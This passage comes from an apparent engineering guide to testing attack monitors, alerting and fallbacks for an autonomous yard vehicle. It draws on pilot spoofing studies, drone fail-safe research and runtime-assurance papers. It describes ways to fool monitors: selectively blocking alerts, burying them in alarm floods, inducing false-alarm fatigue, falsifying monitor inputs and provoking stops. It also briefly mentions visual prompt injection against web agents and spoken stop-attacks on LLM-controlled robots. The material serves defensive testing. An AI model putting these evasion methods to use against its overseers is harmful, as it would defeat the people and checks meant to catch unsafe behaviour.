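To test alert delivery, testers cut the vehicle's connection just before the attack starts. The vehicle should stop without help, warn people nearby with a horn and a lamp, and store the alert until the connection returns. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends storing monitoring data this way on devices with intermittent connections. But a stored alert that arrives 20 minutes late is useful only for investigating the attack.

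The control room therefore needs to detect when a vehicle stops sending messages as well. If every vehicle sends a status message once a second, software in the control room can raise an alert after five seconds without one. The best limit depends on the site. If containers block each vehicle's radio for six seconds ten times a day, a five-second limit produces ten useless alerts per vehicle per day.

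An attacker who controls the link could block only the alerts and let the status messages through, so the control room's display looks normal. Numbering and signing every message exposes this, because a blocked alert leaves a gap in the numbers. Testers should try blocking everything, blocking only alerts, delaying alerts by a minute and replaying old status messages. Numbering does not help if the attacker controls the vehicle's own software and stops it from creating the alert. Only an outside source, such as a yard camera, can then reveal the problem.

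Attackers can also bury an alert among others. Testers can send 500 minor alerts in a minute, with one failed integrity check at the start, in the middle or at the end. The alert for the failed check should reach the top of the screen within the usual 2 s each time. If the software discards everything above a limit on messages per minute, it can lose that alert. Merging repeated alerts into one line with a count is safer. The Canadian Centre advises operators to set thresholds so that serious events trigger immediate action and staff can review lesser anomalies without alert fatigue.

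### Student pilots without an alarm

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to spoofing when nothing warns them. Thirty student pilots made three flights in a simulator set up as a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. Between Naples and Fort Myers in Florida, false distances, times and headings led towards the wrong airport. On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading towards the parallel runway. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to zero.

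| Experience | Students | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners without a licence | 7 | 52.3 s |
| Private licence or instrument rating | 14 | 46.9 s |
| Commercial licence or instructor rating | 9 | 42.0 s |
| All | 30 | 46.7 s |

All the students seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. The more experienced ones were more likely to use the radio when unsure, and experience was also associated with how well students handled the attacks.

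Durieux and colleagues report that experience had a highly significant effect on response time (F = 221.90). However, comparing the three average times with the experience-level numbers 1, 2 and 3 gives exactly this figure. The test therefore seems to have shown only that times of about 47 s are larger than numbers of about 2. The 10-second gap between beginners and advanced students may be real, but confirming it would require comparing the individual times.

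The researchers deliberately left out alarms, backup systems and air traffic control, which probably made the students slower than they would be on a real flight. But the simulator could not falsify the map display, which kept showing the aircraft's true position and made the attack easier to detect. Some students also took risks that would have been seriously hazardous in the air, and airline crews might respond differently.

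In two of the three flights, the false reading was airspeed. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, which false satellite signals would not change, so instrument failure was a sensible first guess. A wrong guess still matters after the immediate danger has passed, as the erased logs at the Polish heating plant showed.

### Airline pilots with false alarms

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested 30 airline pilots on three simulated attacks, two of which set off alarms. In one, a false "pull up" warning sounded about 500 ft above the ground on the final approach. Twenty pilots broke off the landing, on average at 404 ft, or about 8 s after the warning at a normal descent rate of 700 ft per minute. The other ten landed, and seven of them had recognized the alarm as false. Of the 20 who broke off the landing, 11 switched the warning system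 off before their second approach, and another did so later.

In another attack, nonexistent aircraft triggered a series of collision alerts, some with instructions to climb or descend. On average, pilots received 4.5 such instructions before they switched to a mode that doesn't give them. Of the 30 pilots, 26 reduced the alerts, and 11 of those eventually turned the system off. The pilots had no checklist for false collision alerts. Their responses varied widely, and two flew back to the departure airport.

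The remaining attack raised no alarm. A false landing signal guided the aircraft to a point about 2 km too far along the runway, which put it 107 m too high. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the approach, on average at 930 ft, with just over a minute left before touchdown. Many said the problem was hard to identify until they could see the runway's guidance lights.

Pilots therefore acted within seconds when an alarm had a well-practised response, but took much longer to recognise that something was wrong when they had no such alarm. The two studies aren't exactly comparable because they used different pilots, aircraft and tasks. Smith and colleagues' pilots also flew without the usual second crew member, and they knew the study was about cyber attacks, which probably made them quicker to suspect one.

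The well-practised response also gave the attacker a reliable way to disrupt a landing. After a few repetitions, many pilots disabled the safeguard, even though its detector was as sensitive as before. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for a week before the real attack.

Smith and colleagues did not follow the false alarms with a real one, so they measured the loss of trust but not its effect on a later emergency. The yard's testers could measure that effect in a simulator by giving one group of operators several false alarms before a simulated attack, giving another group only the attack, and comparing the response times.

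### False ground warnings on real flights

Airliners carry a system that compares their position with a stored terrain map and warns the crew of high ground ahead. A false satellite position or altitude can trigger that warning at cruising height. Good Morning America's *How electronic warfare is affecting civilians and aviation* describes a crew who heard "Terrain ahead, pull up" at 36,000 ft. The captain knew the highest mountain was 20,000 ft, recognized the spoofing and reported it. The crew disconnected the warnings after an hour.

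Some crews have heeded such warnings. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), written largely by pilots, cites 2,021 reports of satellite interference filed by controllers at one air traffic control centre from January to July 2024. These included 36 false ground warnings and 8 climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, also mentions rapid, uncoordinated climbs. It notes that "pull up" warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew obeying a false one could climb towards another aircraft with less protection than usual.

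Repeated false warnings have affected real crews much as they did crews in the simulator. OPSGROUP found that crews had begun to distrust ground warnings and respond late, and that some had missed other, valid warnings among the many false ones. One crew comment was "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". These accounts come from people who chose to contribute, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* quotes Ron Hay, president of an international federation of pilots' associations, as calling this normalization "the true danger". Hay still considers the interference an operational problem that passengers need not worry about.

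OPSGROUP advises crews to distinguish between two kinds of ground warning. The basic kind uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Satellite spoofing does not affect these warnings, so crews should obey them without delay. This rule would not protect crews from an attacker who targets the radio altimeter itself, as Smith and colleagues assumed for the false terrain warning in their experiment.

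The yard vehicle's alerts can support the same distinction by naming the sensors that triggered them. If an alert reads "Satellite and wheel positions disagree; vehicle stopping," the operator knows which readings to distrust. An obstacle alert from the laser sensor would still need an immediate response.

### Fifty false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one vehicle can overwhelm a control room. At the 2.5 m threshold from the spoofing tests, each yard vehicle raises a false alarm about every 20 days. A control room that supervises 1,000 such vehicles receives

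1,000 / 20 = 50 false alarms a day,

or one every 29 minutes on average. If each takes 5 minutes to check, they use more than four hours of working time a day. Because they arrive at random, about one in six comes within 5 minutes of the previous one, while the operator is still busy.

If one real attack occurs each year, operators must recognize it among 18,250 false alarms. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

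Grouping alarms by place helps expose an attack on several vehicles at once. If the 1,000 vehicles work in 50 yards of 20, each yard has about one false alarm a day, and the chance that another follows within a minute is 1 in 1,440. Across all 50 yards, two false alarms would occur within a minute of each other in the same yard about once a month. An urgent alert for such pairs would add little work if false alarms are independent. But a new stack of containers that reflects satellite signals could affect several vehicles together and make the pairs more frequent. Grouping also doesn't help expose an attack on a single vehicle.

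Tests of whether operators notice and understand alerts should include the alarms they normally receive. Operators in a quiet room who receive only simulated attacks will perform much better than they would on an ordinary shift. A fairer test mixes one simulated attack into a normal day's 50 alarms and records whether the operator notices it, how long that takes and what the operator thinks has happened.

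### Announced and unannounced exercises

In an announced exercise, operators know when the attack will come. Such an exercise can check that the screens work, the telephone numbers are current and the staff know how to close the yard. It shows little about whether operators would notice an attack at four in the morning, or suspect one at all. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots struggled with even well-known stall procedures when the stall came in unexpected conditions. Their own experiment was a compromise, since participants knew the subject but not the timing or kind of attack.

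Surprise exercises carry risks. An operator who believes the attack is real might stop a loaded vehicle abruptly or call the police, and one who suspects an exercise might ignore a real emergency. The yard's testers can reduce both risks by showing a simulated vehicle on the real control screen, telling the emergency services beforehand, and placing an observer in the room who can end the exercise. They also need an agreed phrase that means an event is real, and should postpone the exercise if the operators are already dealing with an incident.

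Unannounced exercises should never involve live radio interference. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the US aviation authority and the military run live tests to prepare crews and evaluate equipment, and it lists the public notices that announce them. Even announced tests can affect outsiders. According to FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference*, the US military was jamming GPS in the area when a small aircraft crashed on its approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing at least one person. The preliminary investigation report does not establish how far the jamming contributed.

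Operators deserve some protection too. Staff can agree in advance to a programme of exercises without knowing the dates, and testers should explain each exercise to them as soon as it ends. The results should lead to better alerts and training, not punishment. Both simulator studies had ethics board approval, and an employer can similarly ask someone outside the control room to review its plans.

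Frequent exercises can become another source of false alarms. If a control room has one convincing exercise a week and one real attack a year, 52 of every 53 apparent attacks are exercises. Some pilots in Smith and colleagues' study warned that careless training could teach crews to ignore or distrust their systems. Operators should therefore treat every apparent attack as real until the observer says otherwise, and nobody should criticize them for stopping a vehicle that turns out to be safe.

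### Which deadlines a person can meet

On the scenario card, braking must begin within 2 s, and the vehicle leaves its free space after 4 s. The airline pilots took about 8 s to act on a loud alarm they had practised for. If the yard vehicle's operator took the students' average of 46.7 s, a sideways drift of 0.5 m/s would carry the vehicle 23 m off its path.

| Task | Time available | Who should do it |
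|---|---|---|
| Brake for an obstacle or a false position | 0.67 s to 2 s | The vehicle |
| Warn people nearby | A few seconds | The vehicle |
| Pause other vehicles after two alarms in one yard | A few seconds | Control-room software, with each vehicle still able to stop itself |
| Decide whether to close the yard and send someone to look | Several minutes, with the affected vehicles stopped | The operator |
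| Save the logs, find the cause and release the vehicle | No fixed limit while the vehicle stays safely stopped | The operator and a technician |

As with the monitor's own delay, a person's deadline should depend on the slowest response, not the average. If the slowest of 20 responses in unannounced exercises came four minutes after the alert appeared on the screen, a ten-minute deadline for closing the yard would be reasonable, but a three-minute one would not. Twenty exercises may not include a time when the operator has left the room, so the vehicles must remain safe even if nobody answers.

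## Testing the fallback

If nobody answers an alert, only the fallback protects people near the yard vehicle. A fallback test has to cover five questions, and a vehicle that passes on only four can still hurt someone.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the switch happen? | The monitor raises an alarm, but the planner keeps control |
| Does it happen in time? | The vehicle is still moving when it leaves its free space |
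| Does the fallback work without the distrusted input? | The vehicle drives back to its bay by the false satellite position |
| Is the final state safe at that place? | The vehicle stops across the route that ambulances use |
| When may normal operation resume? | The vehicle drives off as soon as the attacker pauses |

### The time budget

In the spoofing tests, a monitor that predicts the position from the wheels alone detected a sideways drift of 0.2 m/s after 7.5 s. At that rate, the vehicle uses up its 2 m of free space in 2 / 0.2 = 10 s. Stopping takes 2 s, so braking must begin by 8 s. If switching takes 0.3 s, the vehicle is at a standstill after

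7.5 + 0.3 + 2 = 9.8 s,

and passes with 0.2 s to spare. This rule is slightly strict because it assumes that the vehicle moves sideways at the full 0.2 m/s until it stops. A vehicle that holds its heading while braking would stop 1.76 m off its path. Designers should not rely on the difference, since brakes that pull to one side could use it up.

Any one of these small changes makes the vehicle miss the 10 s limit:

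| Change | Time at standstill |
|---|---|
| The alarm threshold rises from 1.5 m to 1.55 m | 10.05 s |
| An ordinary satellite error of 0.1 m happens to oppose the attack | 10.3 s |
| A busy processor adds 0.3 s to the switch | 10.1 s |
| Wet ground reduces braking from 1.5 to 1.3 m/s² | 10.1 s |
| The monitor checks the residual only once a second | Up to 10.8 s |

The monitor in the spoofing tests checked once a second. If the attack starts at a random moment between checks, the vehicle meets the deadline in about one run in five. Checking every 0.2 s solves this, but could raise up to five times as many false alarms.

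A faster drift also makes the vehicle fail, even though the alarm comes sooner. For a drift of v metres per second, the vehicle passes only if

1.5/v + 0.3 + 2 ≤ 2/v, so v ≤ 0.5 / 2.3 ≈ 0.22 m/s.

The alarm always comes after the vehicle has drifted 1.5 m of the 2 m it is allowed, and a fast enough drift covers the remaining 0.5 m before the vehicle can stop. If the vehicle holds its heading perfectly, the limit is a drift of about 0.38 m/s. Passing a test at 0.2 m/s therefore doesn't show that the vehicle would pass at 0.5 m/s, so testers need to increase the drift speed until the vehicle fails.

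The time budget has to allow for the slowest switch to the fallback as well as the slowest alarm. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) sets out a similar budget for mobile networks, where the AI's decision, the safety check and the enforcement of the result must together fit within the control loop. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), another network study, enforcement took a median of 265 ms over 750 measurements, but the slowest took 339 ms. An allowance of 0.3 s would therefore cover the median but not the slowest case.

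In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested collision alarms on a simulated model car with a nominal speed of 3 m/s, the same as the yard vehicle's. For each collision, they calculated the last moment at which braking could have prevented it. Braking could have prevented 309 collisions, but in 78 of them the alarm came too late, typically by 0.05 s. A test that only counted alarms would have scored all 78 as successes. Delaying the sensor data by 50 ms raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 578, and a 100 ms delay raised it to 969.

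They then took 85 collisions that only their new alarm had flagged in time and reran them with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. This is a good way to test a fallback because it measures whether the fallback prevents the collision. But they had not yet tried the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed.

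The distance the vehicle strays before it switches to the fallback matters as well as the delay. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reports both for a simulated ArduPilot drone. In one set of runs, the drone's fail-safe triggered about 1.2 s after the attack began.

### A fallback that uses the false data

Suppose the yard vehicle's fallback steers by the satellite position and drives the vehicle back to its bay instead of stopping it. When the system switches to the fallback after 7.8 s, the vehicle is 1.56 m off its path. The false position keeps drifting, so the vehicle leaves its free space 2.2 s later, even though the monitor and the switch both worked.

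Testers will miss a fallback's dependence on the spoofed satellite receiver if they end the attack when the alarm sounds. They should continue the attack until the vehicle has stopped, and in some runs strengthen it after the switch to the fallback. They can also repeat the run and disconnect the receiver at the alarm. If the fallback behaves differently in the repeat run, it depends on the receiver.

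Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, found that attackers could exploit the safety modes of consumer drones. The researchers wanted to steer hostile drones away from places such as airports. All four models they studied had a fallback that hovered without GPS. Two DJI models returned to GPS-based hovering as soon as they received a signal again, even a false one, and a Parrot model resumed its route. This recovery procedure suited signals lost between tall buildings, but did not account for spoofing. The 3DR Solo stayed in its fallback once triggered, so false signals no longer affected it. The researchers could still steer it, but only while they avoided triggering the fail-safe.

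Those drones are now old, and at least one later model behaved differently. In *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022), a DJI Mavic 2 Pro rejected false signals that its handheld controller accepted. The researchers inferred that DJI had added countermeasures to its software. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, by Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, examined how hard it is to control a drone fully without crashing it when its software and vision sensors also affect its flight. A drone that rejects the false signal passes the spoofing test, but its fallback has not run. To test the fallback, testers have to introduce the false position after the receiver, as the scenario card does.

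Other researchers have designed responses that avoid the distrusted input. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (Rigoni, Scremin and Conti, 2024) describes a routine that returns a drone to its take-off point without satellite navigation, even in wind. The routine assumes that the attack has already been detected, so it still needs a monitor. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a method that does not assume in advance that any sensor is trustworthy. It compares past readings to work out which states are plausible, then changes the drone's command only as much as safety requires. The researchers tested it on a real drone.

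### When the monitor's own data is false

The monitor that triggers the fallback may read the same false data as the AI. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out when such a monitor can still switch correctly. He studied a mobile network in which learned software shifts load between cells, and a monitor hands control to a simpler program as a cell nears overload. An attacker who owns phones on the network can falsify the measurements they send, but not those from counters inside the base station.

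When an attacker controls q measurements, the monitor can switch correctly only if the safety-relevant state can still be worked out after removing any 2q of them.

The yard vehicle shows why the number is 2q and not q. As with the earlier cross-checks, a monitor with two sources that disagree cannot determine which one is false. A third independent source gives a majority of two to one. If two sources could be false, the vehicle would need five sources.

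Al-Eryani proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient when measurements have no noise and the monitor leaves the AI in control until the system has left its normal range. The yard vehicle avoids the problem by stopping whenever its two sources disagree, though this causes some needless stops.

Earlier analyses assumed that the monitor was always right or made random errors. If a monitor misses one dangerous moment in 1,000, engineers can estimate the risk over a year of operation, but an attacker's choices have no such rate. Al-Eryani describes this as a change "from a rate into a discontinuity": up to the limit on q, a noise-free monitor decides correctly every time, but with one more false measurement the attacker can create a dangerous state that looks exactly like a safe one.

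In a simulated network of six cells and eight measurements, the limit was one false measurement. Al-Eryani then falsified two and compared several monitors:

| How the monitor decides | When it switched | Highest load deviation (1 = overload) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the possible state that suits the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Finds the best fit to all the measurements | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches as soon as the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
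| Switches when any possible state is too close to overload | Step 13 | 0.58 |

The last rule is the best in theory, because it cannot miss a dangerous state among the possible ones and does not switch merely because those states disagree. It must also account for its own delay. When the monitor used an estimate from a few steps earlier without updating it, the network became overloaded at step 16, but the monitor did not switch until step 18. Al-Eryani points out that even a version that accounts for delay cannot stop an attacker from forcing a switch by pushing the system towards its limit.

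Adding one trusted measurement can sharply increase the number of false measurements a system tolerates. With two trusted base-station counters, the network tolerated one false measurement. Adding a third allowed all six phone measurements to be false, because the three counters were enough to determine the state. Reducing what the monitor had to track also helped. A monitor that tracked only the total load tolerated three false measurements instead of one. The yard vehicle's monitor similarly needs only the sideways distance from the path, so its designers could look for one trustworthy way to measure that.

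An attacker may also cause real trouble without falsifying anything, for example by using many phones in one cell. The monitor then has accurate data, but the fallback may be too weak. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the fallback handled two extra sessions per period but failed at five. For the yard vehicle, the equivalent test is full braking with the heaviest load on the steepest wet slope.

These results assume a simplified model and an attacker who knows that model exactly and always falsifies the same measurements. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials. Designers can therefore plan for the limit as a worst case, but it doesn't predict how often attacks succeed.

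### GUARDIAN's guarantee

Al-Eryani limits how many measurements can be false, but not how large the errors can be. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) lets the attacker alter every pixel of the camera image, but limits how much each pixel can change.

At every step, a verification tool calculates the range of positions that the vision network could report for any image within that limit. GUARDIAN widens the range by the network's known error. It then keeps the planned command u only if

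min V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0.

Here f gives the next state, and the minimum is taken over every possible current state s and disturbance d, such as wind. V is at least zero for states from which the system can remain safe. If the planned command fails this check, GUARDIAN replaces it with the command whose worst-case V is highest.

The researchers simulated a camera-equipped aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Under attack, the aircraft left the runway unless it used GUARDIAN. Each step took about 0.03 s on a desktop processor, so an edge device would need its own timing test.

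The guarantee that the system stays safe has several assumptions:

- The system starts in a safe state.
- The change to the image and the network's ordinary error both stay within known limits.
- Near the edge of the safe region, steering in one direction helps from every possible position. Engineers can check this beforehand.
- The range of possible positions is small enough. The system has to check this at every step.
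- The proof covers a single control input, such as steering.

A printed pattern can change some pixels far more than the small limit in the simulation, so the guarantee would not cover the stickers and umbrellas in the earlier tests. Testers should attack at the stated limit, then above it, and also make the step-by-step check fail. The designers need a response for when that check fails, such as full braking.

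### Stops that an attacker provokes

An attacker who cannot make the vehicle hit anyone may try to stop it instead. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies attacks that place objects near the road to make a self-driving car's planner so cautious that the car may never reach its destination. Planners can also be too cautious without an attack. The paper cites a Waymo car that was stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking the road.

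Robots that take spoken instructions have a similar weakness. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) reports that short warnings such as "stop immediately" halt a robot controlled by a language model, even though the model is behaving as its developers intended. Filtering out such words would prevent the attack but also remove a worker's genuine warning. Liu and colleagues point out that losing the use of a robot at a critical moment can be as serious as a dangerous movement.

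Stops provoked by an attacker are at least easy to notice. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that passes doubtful maintenance decisions to a person. An attacker could falsify the sensor data to trigger this handover every time, and the paper offers no defence against this. But it notes that an unusually high handover rate across the whole fleet is evidence of an attack. A yard with 20 vehicles and about one false alarm a day could also treat ten alarms in an hour as evidence of an attack, although a shared fault could also cause them.

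Testers should measure how much work an attacker can prevent. If releasing a stopped vehicle takes 5 minutes and the attacker triggers a stop after every 5 minutes of driving, the vehicle loses half its working time. Staff may then want to switch off the monitor, as many pilots did with theirs after repeated false alarms. A second fallback could make this less tempting by letting the vehicle drive at 0.5 m/s, guided by wheel sensors and ground markings. At that speed, it stops in about 8 cm. The slow mode needs its own spoofing tests, because an attacker may try to force the vehicle into it.

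A stopped machine can also be easier to break into. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, modelled a chemical plant where the prescribed response to a fault, such as switching to maintenance mode or opening a diagnostic connection, can expose computers to new attacks. Their planning software found a sequence in which one attack causes a fault, the safety response to that fault enables a second attack, and the second attack leads to a critical failure. The failure looked unreachable when they left the safety response out of the model. They confirmed every step on a test bench. The yard's testers can trigger the fallback, list every connection and account that the stopped vehicle accepts, and compare that list with the one for normal driving.

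### Where machines stop, and how many stop at once

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, many in the middle of the road. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause. Nobody was hurt, but according to GDN Online, some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Each of these stops would pass a fallback test that checks only whether the vehicle comes to a halt.

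Testers should trigger the yard vehicle's fallback at the worst places on its route, such as a blind bend, a ramp and a rail crossing. Suppose the vehicle is on the crossing and needs another 4 m to clear it. That takes 1.3 s at full speed, but the time budget has only 0.2 s to spare, so the vehicle can't clear the crossing in time, and stopping would leave it on the rails. The designers have to prevent this, for example by lowering the speed limit near the crossing.

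Machines that fall back at the same time can also obstruct one another. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

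A drone show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 is a partial example of fallback across a fleet. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, is examining the loss of 89 drones, an investigation expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off. In its statement in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, Skymagic attributed the fail-safe landings to "compromised positional accuracy" and said no drone left the show's safety boundary. Skymagic also stressed that the interference was not deliberate (DroneXL, 2026), so the case is not evidence about attacks.

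Only part of the fleet fell back. According to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour*, the main fleet landed safely, while 83 drones came down in the water and six on a boardwalk. Nobody was injured, but pedestrians use the boardwalk. Mejias and Roberts (2026) write in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that an aircraft cannot pull over to the side of the road. It has to find a safe landing place within reach.

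The yard's testers can simulate a false satellite signal that stops all 20 vehicles at once. They should repeat the simulation with the vehicles in different positions and check whether a fire engine could still get through. If one operator releases the vehicles and needs 5 minutes for each one, the last vehicle waits 100 minutes, or longer if the vehicles have to move in a particular order.

### Stops that do not depend on the AI

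The Canadian Centre asks for kill switches that work independently of the AI. Testers can check this by freezing the AI's computer, cutting its power, disconnecting the network and loading a wrong settings file, pressing the switch after each. The vehicle should stop within its usual braking distance of 3 m every time. A stop command that passes through the AI's computer would fail when that computer is frozen. Hsiao and colleagues describe a related weakness in the drone autopilot PX4, whose fail-safe logic sits inside the same flight-control firmware that it protects.

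A watchdog is a small circuit that applies the brakes when the main computer stops sending it a regular pulse. Testers can check the circuit by freezing the computer. But an intruder's software could keep sending the pulse while driving the vehicle dangerously, so a watchdog does not replace a stop button.

Attackers can also forge or block remote fallback commands. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) describes this problem in mobile networks. A forged command mainly deprives the operator of the AI's benefits, while blocking a genuine command may leave a failing model in control. Authenticating commands prevents forgery but not blocking, so the paper recommends a fallback that the device can start by itself when it loses contact.

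On the yard vehicle, the handheld stop button could send a signed "continue" message ten times a second, and the brakes could engage after 0.5 s without one. The vehicle would travel 1.5 m in that time and another 3 m while braking, so the tester needs at least 4.5 m of clear ground ahead of the vehicle. Anyone who jams the radio could stop the vehicle, which is acceptable in a yard. The same design would be dangerous on a drone if losing contact cut its motors above a crowd.

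### When to trust the system again

Because an attacker may only have paused, the scenario card keeps the vehicle stopped until a person releases it. Testers should try to get round that rule:

| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The attack pauses for 1 s, 30 s and 10 minutes | The vehicle stays stopped each time |
| Someone restarts the vehicle or changes its battery | The vehicle still needs a release |
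| An operator releases it while the position is still false | The vehicle refuses to move |
| The attack resumes just after a proper release | The monitor raises a new alarm, and the vehicle stops inside its free space |

The third test can reveal a serious fault in the release procedure. Suppose the vehicle has stopped 1.76 m off its path, while the false satellite position still places it on the path. If the release procedure restarts the navigation software and takes the starting position from the satellite receiver, the residual goes back to zero. The vehicle has only 0.24 m of free space left. A drift of 0.2 m/s uses that up in 1.2 s, but the next alarm would take another 7.5 s. The software must take its starting position from something the attacker cannot falsify, such as a ground marking.

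A minimum waiting period between changes of control prevents rapid switching back and forth, but it is not enough on its own because an attacker can wait longer. *Taming the Agentic RAN* sets the period at 8 s because the whole control loop took about 7 s to respond. The test software will not start with a period shorter than that delay.

Watching a parked vehicle does little to reveal a false satellite position, because a false position that stays still agrees with wheels that show no movement. After checking the starting position against a ground marking, a technician should drive the vehicle slowly through a clear area and compare the satellite position with the wheel readings and with further markings. At 0.5 m/s, a 20 s comparison covers 10 m. The technician stays beside the vehicle with the stop button in case the attack resumes, and at that speed the vehicle needs only 8 cm to brake.

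## Reading the results: error rates, sample sizes and adaptive attackers

A monitor's detection rate means little unless testers also report how often it stops the yard vehicle needlessly and how much harm still gets through. Five measures belong together:

| Measure | What to report for the yard vehicle |
|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Share of attack runs without an alarm in time, for each type and strength of attack |
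| False alarms | Number per day of ordinary driving, and how many days the testers observed |
| Detection delay | The delay in every run, including the slowest |
| Remaining harm | How far the vehicle strays, or how fast it hits something, with all safeguards on |
| Lost service | Working time lost to needless stops, including the wait for release |

An average delay can hide failures. Suppose one monitor always takes 1.2 s, while another takes 1 s in 18 runs out of 20 and 3 s in the other two. Both average 1.2 s, but the limit on the scenario card is 1.5 s, so the second monitor fails one run in ten. Testers also need to report runs with no alarm. If they leave these out, a monitor that misses the hardest attacks gets a better average than one that detects them late.

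An alarm that comes too late to prevent harm counts as a miss. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which covers AI that operates web pages, counts an attack as successful if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. Tests of the yard vehicle need a stricter rule, because the alarm must also leave the vehicle enough time to stop.

Testers also have to measure the right outcome. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against patches, which are patterns that hide a person from a detector. The defence that protected the detector best was only average at locating patches. Another protected it almost as well but needed about 30 s per image, in which time the yard vehicle would travel 90 m.

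A single overall score can hide weak performance against attacks. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, study a network that runs its first layers on an edge device and the rest on a server. A classifier labels the data passing between the two as clean, faulty or attacked. One version of the classifier scored 98.65% overall, recognising 99.2% of clean samples and 97.9% of faulty ones but only 86.9% of attacked ones.

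### What a landing monitor costs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured remaining harm and lost service for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing. A monitor accepts or rejects each picture. The researchers divide three counts by the total number of pictures:

- **Safety gain:** the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the picture.
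- **Residual hazard:** the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the picture.
- **Availability cost:** the model is right and the monitor rejects the picture.

The first two always add up to the model's own error rate, which was 0.202 on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways.

They tried three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned approach. Another checks whether the picture's brightness, colour and detail resemble those of the training pictures. The third looks for patterns in the model's internal values that are unlike those of its correct answers.

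| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Approach check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Picture check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model check | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Approach and model checks | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three checks together roughly halved the residual hazard, but they also rejected 39% of the pictures that the model had read correctly (0.311 out of 0.798). Only about one rejection in four prevented an error. Adding the picture check to the other two lowered the hazard by 0.022 but raised the rejection of correctly read pictures by 0.108, or about five for each error caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

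The next test used degraded pictures. Under the strongest noise, the model misread 81.6% of them. The picture check reduced the residual hazard to zero, but only by rejecting every picture, including the 18.4% that the model had read correctly. Under medium frosted blur, the same check reduced the hazard only from 0.386 to 0.327. An average over all the types of damage would hide that weakness, which an attacker could exploit.

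The study scores each picture separately, but a landing produces a sequence of them. A single error may do no harm if the next picture corrects it, but several in a row could be disastrous. The approach check also relies on position data, which was accurate throughout the experiment but could be falsified by satellite spoofing.

### Twenty-nine failures out of 31

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor called FAME on a pedestrian detector in simulated driving. Under FAME's rule, the detector must report a pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times without any sign of trouble. FAME caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

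Thirty-one failures are a small sample. FAME detected 29 of them, and the exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99% for the true detection rate. At the lower limit, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 29 or more detections, and at the upper limit, only a 2.5% chance of 29 or fewer. FAME might therefore miss as few as one such failure in a hundred or as many as one in five.

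For the false alarms, there is only an upper limit to find. If the true rate per scene is p, the chance of no false alarm in 100 scenes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.025 gives

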